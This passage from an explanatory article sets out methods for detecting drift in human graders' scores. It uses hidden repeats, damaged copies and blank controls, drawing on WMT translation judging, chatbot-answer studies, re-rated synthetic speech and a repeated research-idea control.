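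When the scoring had changed, the weighted test detected the change 79 per cent of the time on average, and almost every time in at least half of the combinations. A version that uses only the order of the scores averaged 78 per cent. This version does not assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

The detection rates are probably too optimistic for AI evaluation. The smallest simulated change in severity was half a standard deviation of the answers' quality. In the chatbot example, that would be about 0.35 points, more than the whole drift of 0.3. The simulation also gives each score its own independent error, whereas a real grader's habits affect every answer that person scores. With only five graders, the standard errors have to account for this, or the test will raise too many false alarms.

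The weighted test can also miss a change if June's graders score weak answers higher and strong answers lower, because the differences may cancel out. Donoghue and Sgammato include a version that prevents this by squaring the result at each level before adding. This version detected slightly fewer changes overall and gave too many false alarms in five of the 3,150 combinations without a change. An evaluator can also look at the differences level by level, as in the table above.

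### Choosing repeats in an AI evaluation

The simplest way to avoid this is to choose hidden repeats at random from everything the graders scored in March. Lucky and unlucky scores then balance out on average, so the paired test works. The number of repeats an evaluator needs depends partly on how much the system's answers vary from run to run.

Evaluators can easily pick answers by score without meaning to, for example if they saved only the ones that impressed someone or led to complaints. Picking answers by topic or length is safer, provided the scores played no part in the choice, but it measures drift only for answers on that topic or of that length.

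Choosing repeats at random works less well when the system improves quickly. If only a few of March's answers earned a 9 and many of June's do, the evaluator will want to repeat every 9 from March. That is fine as long as the analysis compares answers with the same first score.

That comparison needs second scores from March, which evaluators cannot collect in June. From the first week on, they should therefore have a second grader score a random sample of the outputs. In *Optimizing Reliability Scoring for ILSAs*, Jung, Bezirhan and von Davier (2025) call scoring by two or more people a foundational practice in educational measurement, but a slow and expensive one. NAEP's shares of 5 and 25 per cent suggest that scoring a modest share twice can be enough when there is a lot of material.

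March's second scores also need to come from the same kind of grader as the June rescores. McClellan and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the second grader is chosen at random from the same pool, excluding the first grader. If supervisors gave March's second scores and ordinary graders did the rescoring in June, the difference would include the gap between supervisors and graders. A similar problem arises if graders rescore their own answers from March in June, but March's second scores came from someone else. A harsh grader's low scores will partly stay low when the same person scores the answers again, so the June scores regress toward the mean less than March's second scores did.

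If an evaluator has two March scores for every saved answer, it is easier to use one to pick the repeats and compare June's scores with the other. The second March score played no part in the choice, so chance is as likely to have raised it as lowered it.

Donoghue and Sgammato point out that the same issues arise when an organisation replaces one automated scoring system with another, even an improved version of the first. A developer who updates an AI judge should therefore have the new version rescore old outputs before comparing its scores with the earlier ones.

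### When the saved answer is an AI transcript

Graders can score a pupil's mathematics answer years later from the answer alone, but an AI transcript may depend on an uploaded file, a web page, or search results. If an answer from March cites a page that has since disappeared, graders in June may mark it down because they can't check the source. The evaluator therefore has to save the transcript along with everything else the first graders could see.

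The correct score can also change. An answer that names the current holder of an office may be right in March and wrong in June, and a grader who gives it a lower score in June has not drifted. Such answers are better left out of the repeats.

NAEP's staff can also test for drift separately on each question, because graders train on one question at a time and score all the answers to it before moving on. But an AI evaluation may contain hundreds of questions with only a few answers to each, so the evaluator has to pool answers from different questions. A score of 7 on an easy question and a 7 on a hard one will regress towards different averages. The answers that got second scores in March and the ones that graders rescore in June must therefore have the same mix of questions and systems at each score level, or a difference in the mix could be mistaken for drift.

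Unlike a pupil, a chatbot can also answer the same question again. Regression to the mean then reflects chance variation in the chatbot's answers as well as in the grading. A bad score in March may have come from harsh grading, an unusually poor answer, or both. A developer who reruns only the questions its model did badly on will usually see better scores, even if neither the model nor the graders have changed.

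## Hidden repeats, damaged outputs and blanks in judging machine translation and chatbot answers

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest in which research groups and companies submit translation systems and people score the output. In 2017 it adopted direct assessment as its main scoring method. In the original version, graders see one translated sentence at a time and use a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how well it conveys the meaning of a human translation. Many of the graders were anonymous workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, who earned a fixed sum per batch and could finish fastest by not reading the sentences. The method therefore includes hidden checks among the ordinary translations.

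### The checks in a batch of 100

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, describe a batch with the following contents:

| Items | Number | What a careful grader should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translations by the competing systems | 70 | Score them on their merits |
| Exact repeats of ten of these | 10 | Give about the same score again |
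| Damaged copies of another ten | 10 | Give the damaged copy a lower score |
| Human translations of the sentences behind another ten | 10 | Give the human translation a higher score |

At least 40 other items separate the two items in each pair, and graders can't go back to earlier scores. They take about 25 seconds to judge the meaning of a sentence, so a repeat appears at least 17 minutes or so after the original.

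In their own experiments, Graham and colleagues damaged translations by deleting words or, when graders were judging fluency, by duplicating two words elsewhere in the sentence. The contest organisers used a subtler method, which *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) describes. They replaced a run of words with a random run of the same length from the contest's human translations. The inserted words are usually fluent, so a grader has to read the whole sentence to be sure that something is wrong. WMT calls these items "bad references", and *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes them as damaged human translations rather than damaged system output. For the 2018 contest, after the organisers had removed unreliable graders, Knowles counts 265,387 scores for systems' translations, 26,489 for repeats, 26,003 for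 human translations and 36,924 for damaged items. Damaged items outnumber the other checks because some batches contained no other kind of check.

To decide whether a grader is reliable, the evaluator calculates how far each damaged copy scored below its original and how far apart the two scores for each repeat were. The evaluator then uses a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all these gaps by size, to check whether the gaps for damaged copies rank higher than chance would explain. If the result is not significant at the 5 per cent level, the evaluator discards all of that grader's scores. The evaluator then tests the remaining graders for a significant difference between their first and second scores for the repeats.

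Graham and colleagues tried this out by having Mechanical Turk workers score the systems from the 2012 contest again.

| Task | Graders | Failed on damaged copies | Failed on repeats only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish to English, fluency | 102 | 48 | 1 |
| Spanish to English, meaning | 319 | 225 | 0 |
| English to Spanish, fluency | 37 | 15 | 1 |
| English to Spanish, meaning | 45 | 24 | 0 |

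Between 43 and 71 per cent of the graders failed, nearly all of them on the damaged copies. Only the test on repeats could have revealed drift, but ten repeats are too few to detect a small shift. If the change between a grader's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten changes has a standard error of almost 5, and a real shift of 5 points will usually go unnoticed.

Pooling the repeats from many graders makes the test for drift much more sensitive. Knowles and Lo did this with crowd workers' scores for single sentences from 2018 to 2020 and found an average change indistinguishable from zero, although some individual scores moved by as much as 100 points. The graders were therefore noisy but did not drift together within a batch. Since a batch takes less than an hour, this result can't show whether graders drift over weeks.

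### Whether the filter discards usable graders

A filter that rejects half the graders or more probably rejects some good ones. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that workers can act in good faith and still be too inconsistent to pass, so they refused payment only when someone had clearly answered automatically or with extreme carelessness. They paid for 1,165 batches but could use only 759.

Luck also affects who passes. Suppose a grader's gaps for damaged copies are on average one standard deviation larger than their gaps for repeats. If the gaps follow a bell curve, this grader has roughly a one-in-three chance of failing with ten of each, but about a one-in-fifty chance with 30 of each. Such a grader is therefore more likely to pass after doing more batches. Among those who judged meaning in English-to-Spanish translations, graders who passed had done almost ten batches each and those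 who failed about three. Careless workers may have left sooner, but the larger number of checks could also explain part of the difference.

Filtering graders can distort a trend because it changes who does the scoring. If June's graders each do fewer batches than March's, more of them will fail, and those who remain may be harsher or more lenient than the whole group. An evaluator should fix the filtering rule in advance and calculate the trend both with and without the rejected graders. Knowles and Lo point out that choosing graders because they agree with one another may also remove legitimate differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects.

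### Identical sentences among damaged neighbours

Since 2019, many WMT graders have scored sentences in the order they appear in a document. In some repeated documents, the organisers damaged several sentences and left the rest unchanged. This allowed Knowles and Lo to compare scores for identical translations when the surrounding sentences differed.

In the 2022 contest, untouched sentences that came after at least one damaged sentence scored an average of 1.9 points lower than in the original document (8,924 pairs), while those that came before any damage scored 0.26 points higher (2,378 pairs). In one English–German document, a sentence's score fell from 100 to 67 when it followed three damaged sentences, though most of the later scores hardly changed. The most common change was zero in both groups, so a minority of the scores account for the lower average.

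The effect also appeared in crowd data from 2019 and 2020, but not in data from 2021 or in the 2022 English–Japanese translations. Knowles and Lo suggest that the damaged sentences may make the document inconsistent, or may lead graders to judge what follows more harshly. The damage was severe, and most graders scored the damaged sentences close to 0.

On a ten-point scale, 1.9 points out of 100 is about 0.2 points, or two-thirds of the 0.3-point drift in the example of March's answers. An evaluator who rescored March's answers right after badly damaged ones could miss much of the drift. In a chatbot conversation, one damaged reply may affect the scores of later replies, so it is safer to damage a copy of the whole conversation and use a different conversation as the repeat.

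Checks can also distort the standardised scores of other items. To remove differences in severity between graders, WMT converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the grader's own average, and it includes the checks in that average. In Knowles's example, a batch of four items scores 25, 50, 50 and 75. Each 50 is average, so it becomes 0. If a damaged item that scores 0 replaces one 50, the other 50 becomes +0.39, although the grader's score for it hasn't changed. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving checks out of the average. They should also avoid standardising each month separately, because every month would then average zero, which would remove any real improvement along with the drift.

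### What WMT does now

In 2022 WMT gave all the graders for each of six language pairs a common set of up to 100 translations. Knowles and Lo found large differences in how the graders used the scale. Among the English–Japanese graders, one never gave a score below 52, and correlations between pairs of graders ranged from −0.10 to 0.69. Some graders put nearly all their scores at or near the marks on the slider. The slider had five marks in earlier years and seven in 2022. If a developer redesigns the scoring screen between two rounds of grading, saved outputs may get different scores even though the graders' standards haven't changed.

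WMT dropped its hidden checks in 2025 because they were expensive and not very reliable. Instead, every grader for a language pair completed the same control task once, and WMT collected two scores for every passage. The control task shows how severe each grader is compared with the others, but not whether a grader's standards changed, because nobody did it twice. Giving it to everyone at the start and end of grading would test for drift.

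For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to include every submitted system and have graders compare translations side by side, with weaker systems sampled less and less often. Graders would then see better translations as the contest went on and might become stricter. A control task completed only once could not reveal that change. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the contest's grading software, which lets organisers add attention checks and monitor how often graders pass them.

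Human translations have become less dependable as items of known quality. In 2025, WMT ranked a human translation against the systems in 13 language pairs, and the human translation reached the top group in only six. A grader who scores a system's translation above the human one may now be right. WMT's reference translations for 2026 are machine output that people have edited or software has selected.

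### Repeats and identical pairs in a study of chatbot answers

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used hidden checks in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a study of how alike different AI models' answers are. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of answers to the same question from 1 to 5. They first rated each pair's overall similarity. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form, which includes layout and wording.

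Each person saw 33 or 34 ordinary pairs and eight checks. Three checks repeated earlier pairs with the two answers in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. Two were catch pairs with identical answers. The other three were pairs whose answers differed in content but had matching headings, bullet points and other formatting, to test whether a shared appearance makes answers seem more alike.

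| Rating | Repeats with exactly the same score | Average size of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |

No score changed by more than one point. The identical pairs received the maximum in 46 of 48 judgements, and the other two were 4s that one grader gave for meaning and form.

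These figures show that the graders were paying attention and had fairly stable standards within a session. The figures probably overstate that stability a little. The study took each person about an hour, so 12 items would take only about nine minutes, and a rating from 1 to 5 is easy to remember. The average size of the changes also ignores their direction, so it measures noise rather than drift.

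Graders repeated their own scores most often for meaning, but they also agreed with one another least on that rating. Agreement between graders was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each grader apparently had a stable idea of what counts as the same meaning, but those ideas differed, so a change of graders could have moved the average.

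### What different blanks detect

Qiu and colleagues' identical pairs are one kind of blank control. Four kinds are useful in AI evaluation, and they detect different errors.

| Blank | Correct response | Error it detects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An empty or irrelevant answer | The lowest score | Inattention, or generosity at the bottom of the scale |
| A transcript known to be clean | No faults reported | False alarms |
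| Two identical outputs | A tie, or the maximum similarity | Favouring one side, or imagining a difference |
| An unchanged system presented as one more version | The same average as before, within noise | Drift or expectations that could pass for progress |

An empty answer is a weak test because anyone who looks at the screen will notice it. A fluent, helpful reply to a different question is a better test because the grader must read both the question and the answer to see that they don't match. The scoring guide must say that such a reply earns the lowest score. Otherwise, a grader who gives it a few points for good writing has not made a mistake.

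Clean transcripts serve as blanks for graders who look for faults, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong file. Someone has to confirm beforehand that each transcript is clean, for example by having several experts examine it. If several graders later report the same fault in one, the evaluator should recheck the transcript before blaming them.

When two outputs are identical and graders may call a tie, any preference is an error. If graders must choose, they should pick the left and right answers about equally often. In 30 such pairs, one side or the other would win at least 21 times by chance only about 4 per cent of the time, so that result suggests a habit of favouring one side. This check can't detect generosity, because a grader who overrates both answers equally still calls a tie. Graham and colleagues used a similar check on single scores. When the item to score was the human translation,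 it exactly matched the reference on the screen, yet many careless workers gave it a low score for meaning.

The evaluator enters the same model in June's line-up under two neutral codes, say B and F, so that an unchanged system appears to be one more version. If B averages 6.3 and F averages 6.5, the gap of 0.2 can't be an improvement, so a gap that small between two different versions is weak evidence of one. The gap comes only from the grading if both codes carry the same saved answers, but it also includes the model's run-to-run variation if the model writes new answers for F. Entering the model again in a later month under another code tests whether drift could be mistaken for progress. The people who brief the graders and analyse the scores should not know which codes belong to the same model.

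### How much a clean record on blanks proves

Suppose graders report no faults in 30 clean transcripts. Their true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. If they raise a false alarm on a share p of all clean transcripts, the chance of getting through 30 without one is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record is therefore:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

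With 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator can say only that the rate is no higher than about 9.5 per cent. Adding more blanks lowers this limit only slowly.

| Blanks without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of blanks gives nearly the same answer, unless there are very few blanks. One false alarm in 30 blanks would raise the limit to about 15 per cent.

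A false-alarm rate of 9.5 per cent would be serious if real faults were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a fault and the graders find every one. They would also report faults in about 90 of the 950 clean transcripts, so nearly two-thirds of their reports would be wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the blanks are independent tests. If five graders see six blanks each, the group's limit is still 9.5 per cent, but each grader's rate could be as high as 39 per cent. Repeated judgements of the same material provide less evidence than independent ones. For example, Qiu and colleagues' 48 judgements of identical pairs came from eight people who each rated two pairs in three ways.

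Detecting a change takes even more blanks. If graders raised no false alarms on 30 blanks in March and three on 30 in June, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of all three falling in June even if the rate had stayed the same. That chance would drop below 5 per cent only with at least five false alarms in June and none in March.

### Why easy checks miss drift

A careful grader can drift and still pass every damaged-copy test. Suppose the grader gives a good translation 80 and its damaged copy 5. Weeks later, the grader has become five points more generous and gives similar items 85 and 10. The gap is 75 both times, so the test gives the same result. The test compares graders only with themselves, so it doesn't penalize those whose standards legitimately differ from other people's. But *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma,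 Graham and colleagues, 2017) warns that two sets of scores can agree closely and still share the same bias.

Severe damage is also too easy to spot to reveal that a worker has become more tolerant of small errors. Graham and colleagues wanted to make sure that workers would notice the damage, so they removed four words from a sentence of nine to 15 words, and about a fifth of the words from a longer one. This catches workers who skip the sentence.

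Known-quality items can detect subtler drift if their faults vary in size. An evaluator could take a good chatbot answer, make one copy with a small slip and another with the central fact wrong, and have experts agree in advance on how much each fault matters. Different graders of similar severity would see different copies, so that nobody could compare them. The scores might look like this:

| Item | March | June |
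| --- | --- | --- |
| The good answer | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| The same answer with a small slip | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| The same answer with the central fact wrong | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| A reply to a different question | 1.0 | 1.0 |

June's scores are still in the right order, with the irrelevant reply lowest. But the penalty for the small slip has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6 points, which suggests graders now overlook it more often or treat it as less serious.

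### How to space, reorder and ration repeats

A grader who remembers an answer may also remember its score. If June's graders have become 0.3 points more generous but copy their March scores on a third of the repeats, the measured drift will be only 0.2. Evaluators can make such copying less likely by adjusting the timing, order and number of repeats.

The right interval between showings depends on what the repeats are for. An hour or a day is enough to estimate noise, if scorers see plenty of other items in between. To measure drift from March to June, the items repeated in June must be ones first scored in March. Scorers are also less likely to remember individual answers after a longer interval, although they may remember a strange or funny one for months. Short factual answers are easier to forget, but if the evaluator repeats only those, the result may not hold for other kinds of answer.

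Reordering helps hide a repeat but can also affect how graders judge it. When graders choose between two answers, swapping left and right makes someone who always favours the left appear to have changed their mind. The evaluator can separate this habit from ordinary inconsistency by swapping only half of the repeated pairs. The items around a repeat should be in a new random order, so that graders don't recognise the sequence and the repeat doesn't always follow a bad answer. The item itself, including its wording and any earlier turns of the conversation, has to stay the same.

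Repeats made up 10 per cent of a WMT batch and about 7 per cent of the items in Qiu and colleagues' study. A share this small keeps them inconspicuous and leaves time for new work. If a grader scored 200 answers in March, the evaluator can bring back a different 20 each month for ten months without showing any answer a third time. Blanks need even more variety, since graders will soon recognise an irrelevant reply that keeps coming back. Qiu and colleagues spread their checks through the sequence and always began and ended with an ordinary pair.

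## Old synthetic speech rated again years later

Speech synthesis researchers have saved old output for much longer than chatbot developers have, and listeners have scored some of it again after more than a decade. The usual measure is the mean opinion score, which is the average of listeners' ratings of how natural a short recording sounds, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trofimenko, Kocharyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks for Text-to-Speech evaluation*, still count it among the field's gold standards, though they note that it is expensive and open to listeners' biases.

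Much of the old audio comes from the Blizzard Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2005. Entrants receive the same recordings of a human speaker, build a synthetic voice from them and have it read the same test sentences. Listeners rate the results alongside recordings of the speaker. The Centre for Speech Technology Research in Edinburgh offers audio and ratings from most contests since 2008 in *Submissions and listening test results from previous Blizzard Challenges*, so anyone can rerun an old contest with a new system added.

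The Blizzard Challenge organisers warned early on against comparing scores across years. King and Karaiskos (2009), in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, explain that listeners fit the five-point scale to the range of voices they hear. Human speech can fix the top of the scale, but the rest depends on which systems are in the test. When one entrant asked to withdraw after the 2009 listening test, the organisers removed its name but kept its results in the tables, because the other scores could be interpreted only alongside them.

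### Saved voices from nine contests in one test

In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) ran a new listening test with audio from six Blizzard contests. They also included entries from three Voice Conversion Challenges, in which software makes one person's speech sound like another's, and samples from ESPnet, an open-source speech toolkit. The test covered 187 systems, counting the human recordings, and each of the 304 listeners heard one sample from every system.

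| Source of the audio | Correlation of old and new average scores | Typical size of the change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blizzard 2008 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Blizzard 2009 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Blizzard 2010 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Blizzard 2011 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Blizzard 2013 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Blizzard 2016 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Voice Conversion 2016 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Voice Conversion 2018 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
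| Voice Conversion 2020 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| ESPnet | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Within each contest, the systems that did well the first time did well again, but their scores moved by up to three-quarters of a point. The right-hand column gives the root mean squared error, which doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. Camp, Kenter and colleagues summarise the result in *MOS vs. AB* by saying that old systems tend to score lower today than they did several years ago.

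Ratings of the 2008 voices changed less than ratings of voices from any later Blizzard contest, and ratings of voices from the 2018 conversion contest changed the most. This pattern doesn't fit listeners simply becoming stricter every year, which should have affected the oldest voices most. The test conditions had also changed. The new listeners were native Japanese speakers rating English speech, and Cooper and Yamagishi had reduced all the audio to the same sampling rate (the number of measurements per second in a digital recording), which can remove high frequencies. Some listeners therefore heard a slightly duller copy of the original, which could explain part of any drop in ratings.

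The Blizzard organisers had also tried to link the years by entering the same benchmark systems again. But a benchmark has to build a new voice from each year's recordings, so listeners hear newly generated speech each time. Cooper and Yamagishi found that one benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' ratings of the human speaker, so a more pleasant speaker could make that benchmark look better.

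### A full point lower beside modern voices

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and had listeners rate these voices alongside four modern neural systems. The old voices scored a full point lower than in 2013 on the 1-to-5 scale. Their order stayed the same, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

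An evaluator who used the 2013 voices as an anchor set would conclude that listeners had become one point harsher and add a point to every new score. A modern voice that scored 4.2 would then get 5.2 on a scale that ends at 5. So whatever lowered the old scores can't have lowered all scores equally.

The drop has two main explanations. Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, cite it as evidence that listeners' expectations shift as they get used to better systems, which would be scorer drift. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, attribute it to the better voices in the test. The two explanations are related, since a listener whose phone speaks in a modern voice partly compares the old speech with that voice. But removing the modern systems from the test would undo their effect on the old speech's ratings,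 not a change in listeners' standards.

Published scores reflect both effects and many others. Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2, a well-known speech system, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The three studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decline either effect caused. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises against comparing mean opinion scores from different papers.

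### How better neighbours lower a score

Range-equalizing bias is the tendency to use the whole scale, however good or bad the items are. Suppose a listener rates a human recording 5 and four old voices 4, 3, 2 and 1. The test then adds four modern voices, all better than the best old voice but worse than the human. If the listener spread the nine recordings evenly over the scale, the old voices would get 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. A listener who adjusted the scores only half as much would give the scores in the last column.

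| Old voice | Score among old voices | Score among modern voices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 4 | 3.25 |
| Second | 3 | 2.5 |
| Third | 2 | 1.75 |
| Worst | 1 | 1 |

The listener's idea of natural speech hasn't changed, and the human recording still gets a 5. But three of the old voices now score lower, and the gaps between them have shrunk from 1 point to 0.75. Shrinking gaps could also explain why Le Maguer and colleagues no longer found one of the earlier significant differences, although a single change like that could easily be chance.

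To measure the bias, Cooper and Yamagishi started with their own 187 systems. They kept the best-rated half for a new test, then the best-rated half of those for another, and so on down to 11 systems, five of which were human speech. No listener took part in more than one of the new tests.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest drop from the 187-system test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 points |
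| 46 | 64 | 1.11 points |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 points |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 points |

None of the 11 best systems received a rating of 1 in the original test, but many of their samples did in the new test of those 11. Scores fell most for the systems that ranked low in each new test, while some of the best systems gained up to 0.15 points. Listeners used more of the scale but still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

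Other factors explain part of these drops. The new listeners were native English speakers, and the table shows the most extreme system each time. Cooper and Yamagishi had also chosen systems by their first scores, which can cause regression to the mean. That regression is probably small here, because each original average rests on 304 ratings. If single ratings vary by about one point, chance would typically move such an average by only about 0.06.

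The drops did not get steadily larger as the tests got narrower. If range-equalizing bias were the only cause, a good system should lose more in a test of 11 than a mediocre one loses in a test of 93. The new listeners may simply have been stricter about certain flaws, regardless of which other systems they heard. One comparison avoids this problem because both tests used the same kind of listeners and the same question. In it, a system from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge lost 0.89 points in the test of 23 and 1.28 in the test of 11. The extra 0.39 points is a rough estimate, based on small groups, of how much the other systems in a test can lower a score on their own.

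Narrow tests can also distinguish better between similar systems. Among the 11 best systems, the original test showed two significant differences, and the new one showed 25. An evaluator who wants to compare similar systems should therefore leave poor ones out of the test, but expect different absolute scores.

### Rating the old audio in two kinds of company

The best evidence on drift when the accompanying recordings stay the same comes from Google. Camp and colleagues repeated listening tests from the previous year with the same questions and the same roughly 1,000 recordings. Each naturalness test contained recordings from only one system, so no newer system could affect the scores. The average change was 0.015 points, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.021, which is no sign of drift.

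The first and second tests were probably seven or eight months apart on average. Steady drift at the upper end of that interval would total about half a point over the nine years between the 2013 contest and its repeat. The old voices lost a full point, so much of that loss probably came from rating them alongside better voices. But drift may not have been steady, and listeners' expectations may have changed quickly when neural voices became common.

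Individual tests moved more than the average suggests. The typical difference between a first and second test was 0.068 points, nearly three times what the usual standard error predicted. The usual formula doesn't account for one strict listener lowering many ratings at once. When Camp and colleagues treated each listener's ratings as a group, the predicted difference almost exactly matched the observed one.

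To separate the two explanations, researchers can have today's listeners rate the old audio twice, once with only the systems from its original contest and once among modern systems. The results might look like this:

| When listeners rated the old voices | Company | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Original | 3.5 |
| Today | Original | 3.3 |
| Today | Modern | 2.5 |

The first two rows differ by 0.2 points, which is the change in listeners' standards if today's listeners are similar to those of 2013 and hear the same audio with the same question. The last two rows differ by 0.8 points, which is the effect of the other speech samples in the test.

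Using the same listeners for both of today's tests cancels differences in how harshly people rate. However, someone who has just heard modern voices may still have them in mind when rating the old ones, so half the listeners should start with each test. If the order makes a large difference, the researchers can use only each listener's first test, which leaves two randomly chosen groups to compare.

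*The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for a contest in predicting listeners' ratings. Twenty listeners rated recordings at three sampling rates, first in a separate test for each rate and then in one test with all three, though the order may have been different. The published results cover the predictions but not how far the listeners' scores moved between tests. Software trained on the separate tests made its largest errors on the recordings with the lowest rate. This is consistent with listeners scoring a recording differently depending on what else is in the test, but the software may also have been worse at judging those recordings for other reasons.

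### Constant surroundings for an anchor set

The same thing can happen when an evaluator mixes old chatbot answers with new ones. Suppose that June's graders are 0.3 points more generous than March's, and that a much better model wrote June's answers. March's answers look worse beside June's and lose 0.2 points, so their score rises only from 6.0 to 6.1. The evaluator concludes that the graders drifted by 0.1 points. If June's answers score 7.4 and the mixing doesn't affect their score, the evaluator corrects it to 7.3 when the right figure is 7.1. The model's improvement then looks like 1.3 points instead of 1.1.

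An anchor set therefore needs the same context each time as well as the same items. The simplest way to do this is to save a whole batch, with its original mix of good and bad answers, and have graders score it in one sitting without anything from the new model. They should score it at the start of a working day, because answers they scored an hour earlier are also part of the context. As with any hidden repeats, graders should not be able to recognise the batch.

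Mixing old answers with new ones is still useful for comparing the two models, because graders then see both models' answers in the same context. An evaluator can do both by splitting March's answers at random, then giving graders half as a separate batch and mixing the other half with June's answers. Any difference between the halves beyond chance is the effect of the surrounding answers. The first half has its original surroundings only if graders also scored it as a separate batch in March.

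Another approach is to fix what graders see around each item. In the listening test that Lechler and Balić propose for long-term tracking, listeners rate one system at a time against a clean recording and a deliberately poor one, which audio engineers call an anchor. If the scores for these two fixed recordings move, the evaluator can rescale the rest:

adjusted score = A₀ + (x − A₁) × (R₀ − A₀) / (R₁ − A₁)

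Here x is the new system's score, A is the poor recording's score and R is the clean recording's score, with 0 and 1 marking the first and current rounds. Suppose the poor recording rises from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale and the clean one stays at 90. A new system that scores 70 then has an adjusted score of 30 + 30 × 60/50 = 66. This assumes that listeners have stretched or squeezed the scale evenly between the two recordings. If they have become more tolerant only of small flaws, the adjustment will be wrong in the middle of that range.

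The choice of fixed recordings also affects the scores. When Lechler and Balić replaced the poor recording with a better one, the systems' scores fell and two systems switched places in the ranking. An evaluator who improves the fixed recordings halfway through a study therefore cannot compare later scores directly with earlier ones.

The instructions listeners receive are also part of the context in which they rate a sample. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of audio quality ratings, listeners whose training had explicitly mentioned anchors rated muffled sounds much lower when the sounds served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled sounds.

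## Scientists who unknowingly rated the same research idea twice

Speech researchers could have listeners rescore hundreds of old recordings, but an evaluation that depends on busy experts may have room for only one repeated item per person. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) wanted to know whether an AI system's research ideas had improved between two surveys. They used a single repeated idea to check whether the scientists' judgment had changed instead.

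### The two surveys

Sixty-three researchers from six departments at Duke University completed both surveys, a median of 23 days apart. Each survey took 20 to 30 minutes and contained seven research ideas in random order. Six came from the AI system, and the seventh, the control, came from a published paper. The control was the same in both surveys, but the participants didn't know that any idea would return. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

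For each control, Zhang and colleagues looked for a paper by other people that drew heavily on the participant's work. A language model condensed it into the same template as the AI ideas, with headings such as "Problem" and "Key Insight", so that participants would not recognize the control by its layout. Junior researchers received the same ideas as the head of their research group.

GPT-4o wrote a pool of 100 ideas for each participant by combining a recent paper from the research group with highly cited papers from the same and other departments. A second program, the selector, scored the ideas on the eight qualities and picked six. For the first survey, Zhang and colleagues set the selector's weights by hand, giving half the total weight to originality and departure from established thinking. They then refitted the selector to the first-survey ratings from 41 faculty members and had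 it pick six ideas from the same pools for the second survey. If the refitting worked, the participants should like the second six better.

### How far one person's score can move by chance

The control's average score rose by 0.44 points between the surveys. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so chance alone could explain the rise.

The intraclass correlation between the first and second scores was 0.586. Most participants saw different controls, so consistent differences in strictness between participants raise this correlation, as do differences in quality between ideas. The ideas themselves therefore probably account for less than 58.6% of the variation in scores.

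Individual scores moved much more than the average. The changes had a standard deviation of about 2.24 points. Each change contains the noise of two ratings, so dividing by √2 gives the typical noise in one rating, known as the standard error of measurement:

2.24 / √2 ≈ 1.585

From this an evaluator can work out the smallest detectable change, which is how far a score must move before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults*, a study of brain stimulation, sets out the steps. Multiplying by √2 allows for the noise in both sessions, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 95 per cent confidence:

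1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A researcher who gave the control a 4 in the first survey and an 8 in the second may therefore have applied the same standard both times. Two ratings per person are too few to separate noise from real changes of mind, so the calculation treats every difference between the two scores as noise.

Averaging over 63 people divides the threshold by √63, which brings it down to about 0.55 points. The rise of 0.44 still falls short.

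A change can also matter without being detectable. In *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) distinguish the smallest detectable change from the smallest important one, and prefer to define importance by an outside standard. For research ideas, that standard might be how much higher an idea must score before people choose to work on it. If a developer hopes for a gain of 0.3 points, a drift of 0.4 matters even when a study of this size can't detect it.

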